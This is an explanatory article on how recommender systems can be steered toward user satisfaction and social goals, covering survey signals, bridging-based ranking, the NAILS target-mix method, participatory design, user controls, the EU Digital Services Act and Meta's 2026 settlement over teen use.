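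When Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests identified a video as a match, the user agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Asking people what they want evidently doesn't have to reduce engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) similarly reports that satisfaction and watch time both rose in a seven-day test on a short-video platform.

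The wording of a survey question is itself a value-laden choice. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large social media platform, with about 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They asked users whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Answers to the third question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with "interests", where 1 is a perfect match. The questions therefore overlap, but ranking by each would favor somewhat different videos.

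The Meta researchers had a sensible business reason to prefer the question about returning, since it best predicted whether people came back the next day. But a teenager trying to use her phone less might truthfully say that she will probably be back tomorrow and that nothing she saw was worth her time. Surveys show what users think about the question they were asked, but users don't learn why the company chose that question or how much the answer counts in the ranking.

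### Favouring what opponents both approve of

Bridging is a way of ranking that favours items approved by people who usually disagree. A simple version scores each item by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less:

| Comment on a new housing law | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks the law's opponents | 90% | 20% | 55% | 20% |
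| Explains who would pay | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 45% |

Bridging ranks the explanation above the mockery, which would come first if posts were ranked by average approval. X uses a more elaborate version of bridging to decide which Community Notes, corrections written by users, appear under posts. Its model estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so nobody has to declare a party. A note gets credit only for approval that the raters' viewpoints don't explain.

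The six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X provides only indirect evidence for this method, because it promoted posts based on their content, not on approval from both sides. Real approval data is also scarce, since new posts have no ratings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop with 18 experts, describes much unused potential in signals other than engagement but lists the quantity and quality of data among the main barriers.

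Bridging makes it explicit that approval from opponents counts for more than approval from allies, but someone still has to decide which division to bridge. In the 1950s, most white Americans in both parties disapproved of interracial marriage, so a system that bridged the parties would have buried an article defending it. A system that bridged Black and white readers would have buried the article too, because most white readers would still have disapproved. Agreement between opponents is some evidence that a post is constructive, but it can also mean that they share a prejudice.

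### Setting a target mix

A publisher can also decide what mix of subjects it wants to recommend. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a method called NAILS that moves a news recommender towards such a target without retraining it. If each article belongs to one category, the formula is

new probability = old probability × (target share of the category ÷ its current share)

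The system then rescales the results so that each reader's probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose crime stories have 60% of the model's predicted clicks across all readers and politics has 40%, and the editors want the reverse. The system multiplies the probability for crime by 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 and the probability for politics by 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5:

| Reader | Crime before | Politics before | Crime after | Politics after |
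|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Crime enthusiast | 80% | 20% | 64% | 36% |

The average reader now sees politics first, but the enthusiast still sees crime first. Editors can soften the change with a setting called λ, which runs from 0 to 1:

final probability = λ × new probability + (1 − λ) × old probability

With λ at 0.5, crime and politics would be level at 50% for the average reader.

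Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on past records from Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid. They tried one target that gave every category an equal share and another that copied the mix of articles in lists curated by editors. The second was the researchers' estimate of what editors wanted, since the editors hadn't set a target themselves. Moving towards the editors' mix made the model better at ranking clicked articles above unclicked ones, while moving towards equal shares generally made it worse.

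The researchers also compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each reader's list to fit the editors' target mix. They measured the gap between each reader's top ten articles and that mix, with 0 meaning a perfect fit. CaliRec cut the average gap from 3.80 to 0.50, while the version of NAILS that always picks the highest-scoring articles cut it only to 3.42. But when the researchers pooled all readers' lists, NAILS fitted the editors' mix better than CaliRec did. A publisher therefore has to decide whether each reader's list should match the mix, or only the recommendations as a whole.

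NAILS requires a publisher to write its target down as percentages, which people can argue about. But the percentages don't show what is in each category, so a publisher could meet its target for politics with gossip about ministers' holidays. We also don't know how readers would respond, because the test used only old records. This weakness is common in research on such methods, and *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the field, found only five papers that involved studies with people.

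### Letting other people decide

Editors, engineers and researchers set the targets in these examples. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, argue that the people a system affects should help design it. The levels of participation they describe range from designers informally asking users for opinions to co-production, in which participants have an equal say in the goals, the data, the measures of success and whether to release the system. Participants can also conclude that nobody needs a recommender system.

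Stray and colleagues cite a project that partly did this. It matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks, and representatives of the groups involved helped define the ranking formula. Drivers and food banks are well placed to judge, for instance, how much further a driver should go to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

This would be much harder to do for Facebook. Whoever picked 30 people to represent billions of users would have a lot of influence over the result. Participants can judge their own recommendations, but nobody can tell from one playlist whether a music service is fair to musicians, and the statistics that would show it are difficult even for specialists. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest starting with small systems and acknowledge that much work on suitable methods remains. They also warn about companies that hold a single workshop on a finished design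 and call it participation.

Participation reveals disagreements between groups. A music service's artists may want it to promote their new songs, while listeners want the old hits. Participation doesn't determine whose wishes should prevail, and a company can still influence the answer by choosing whom to invite.

### Do controls work, and does anyone use them?

Companies can also let users decide for themselves, with controls such as Instagram's "Tune Your Algorithm" and Facebook's "Your Algorithm". But according to Stray and colleagues, most people don't use recommender controls. Many don't know the controls exist or what they do, and others find them difficult or see no point in them.

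People are also poor judges of whether a control works. In one study, users were more satisfied with a system that had controls, even though the controls had random effects. In another, users could adjust how diverse their feeds were, but their impressions of that diversity were unrelated to the actual amount. If New York's allegations about TikTok's reset button are true, some users had no way to tell that it did nothing.

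A company could check its user controls by counting how often a topic appears in people's feeds before and after they ask for less of it. Suppose 12 of every 100 posts in some users' feeds are about football, and these users ask for less of it. If the figure is still 11 a week later, the control hardly works, even if the users are satisfied. Publishing the before and after figures for each control would let outsiders compare services. Designers have also proposed showing users which posts a change in settings would add or remove before they confirm it.

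A working control lets a user state what she wants, but it doesn't show her how much weight the system gives her request relative to its other goals.

### Is this paternalism?

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for her own good. The term doesn't describe surveys and controls very well, since they follow what users say. It also doesn't fully describe bridging, which is meant partly to improve how people treat each other, so much of the benefit goes to others. Critics may still call all of this paternalistic because somebody decides what is good for people and arranges their feeds accordingly. A separate objection concerns authority, on the grounds that nobody gave a technology company that job.

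The charge of paternalism is more serious against a target mix. If a woman wants crime stories and her newspaper recommends politics to improve her, the newspaper is being paternalistic. Newspapers have always done some of this, and she can switch to another one. Leaving a social network is harder when all her friends use it. In both cases, a publisher probably shouldn't have a target it would be embarrassed to disclose, and disclosure lets readers object to the target or ask for a way to turn it off.

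Letting users turn bridging off answers most of the charge of paternalism. But if the angriest users all turn it off, bridging may do little to protect the people they are angry with. A company that doesn't let them turn it off may be able to defend this as protecting others, but it shouldn't claim to be doing it for the angry users' own good.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

All of these methods depend on the company's willingness to use them. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, makes some openness compulsory. Platforms must describe their main ranking parameters and tell users about any options for changing them. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. At least once a year, these larger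 services must assess the risks they create, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and children. They must then act to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

The duty to describe parameters reveals which signals matter but usually not how much, so X's published weights went further than the usual description.

Users can compare the personalised feed with the feed without profiling. The company still decides whether to sort the feed without profiling by date, popularity or something else. If that feed shows posts from followed accounts, it may also reflect earlier recommendations, as X's chronological feed did.

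Risk assessments cover harms that no single parameter reveals, such as lost sleep. But the company writes its own assessment and can remove confidential information before publishing it. The public may therefore learn that the company considered a risk, but not how large its data showed the risk to be.

The European Commission has begun to enforce these duties against Meta, issuing preliminary findings in 2026 on young children's access, addictive design and scam adverts. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

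### Meta's settlement with the American states

In the United States, a court order now sets some of the rules. On 26 August 2026, a federal judge in California approved a settlement between Meta and attorneys general who had accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by young people. Meta denies the allegations.

Published figures for the settlement differ. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments listed in the settlement's exhibits and gets a maximum of $17.21 billion over ten years, of which $12.19 billion is guaranteed. States will receive the other $5.02 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits for teenagers and a further condition about payments by Meta's rivals is met. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits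 on teen social media use* (2026) reports a separate agreement with Texas worth over $1 billion. Texas is also the reason some reports count 52 attorneys general and others 51.

By late December 2026, Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow as their default. It must offer this choice to new teenage users within ten days of identifying them, and then every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. These prompts address one weakness of ordinary controls, which is that people don't know about them. Meta may not preselect either answer. Parents who supervise an account can also impose the chronological feed.

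The settlement also sets explicit limits on some errors. If Meta uses a commercial method of checking ages, it must, within a year, mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Anyone can see from these limits that the states consider the mistake worse for younger teenagers. The limits don't cover the opposite error, mistaking adults for teenagers, which stricter checks will probably make more common.

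Exact definitions also let critics find the gaps. Teenagers get two hours a day by default across both apps, but videos of at least 22 minutes don't count. A teenager who has spent two hours on Reels can still watch long videos until the apps lock at midnight. PPC Land points out that this gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards longer videos. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, who notes that the settlement leaves out infinite scroll.

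*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) lists other criticisms, including that the US Constitution's protection of free speech would have prevented lawmakers from imposing some of these changes. Meta agreed to them, but during the second week of a trial in which four states were seeking about $200 billion.

An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of attorneys general, will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can see internal documents and raw data and interview staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but other recommendations are not binding. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but the audits last five, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

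The public will see much less than the states. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The auditor must publish a summary of each report that leaves out confidential material, and the first summary is more than a year away. Parents may therefore read that the time limit works without learning how many teenagers bypassed it.

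The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading claims about how well its safety features for teenagers work. Of the settlement's terms, this one deals most directly with differences between what a company says and what its system does, but the auditor won't check it. The states can enforce it only if most of the committee's six offices agree, and they must first give Meta 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction. A parent who thinks Meta has broken this promise can't sue under the settlement and would have to persuade the attorneys general to act.
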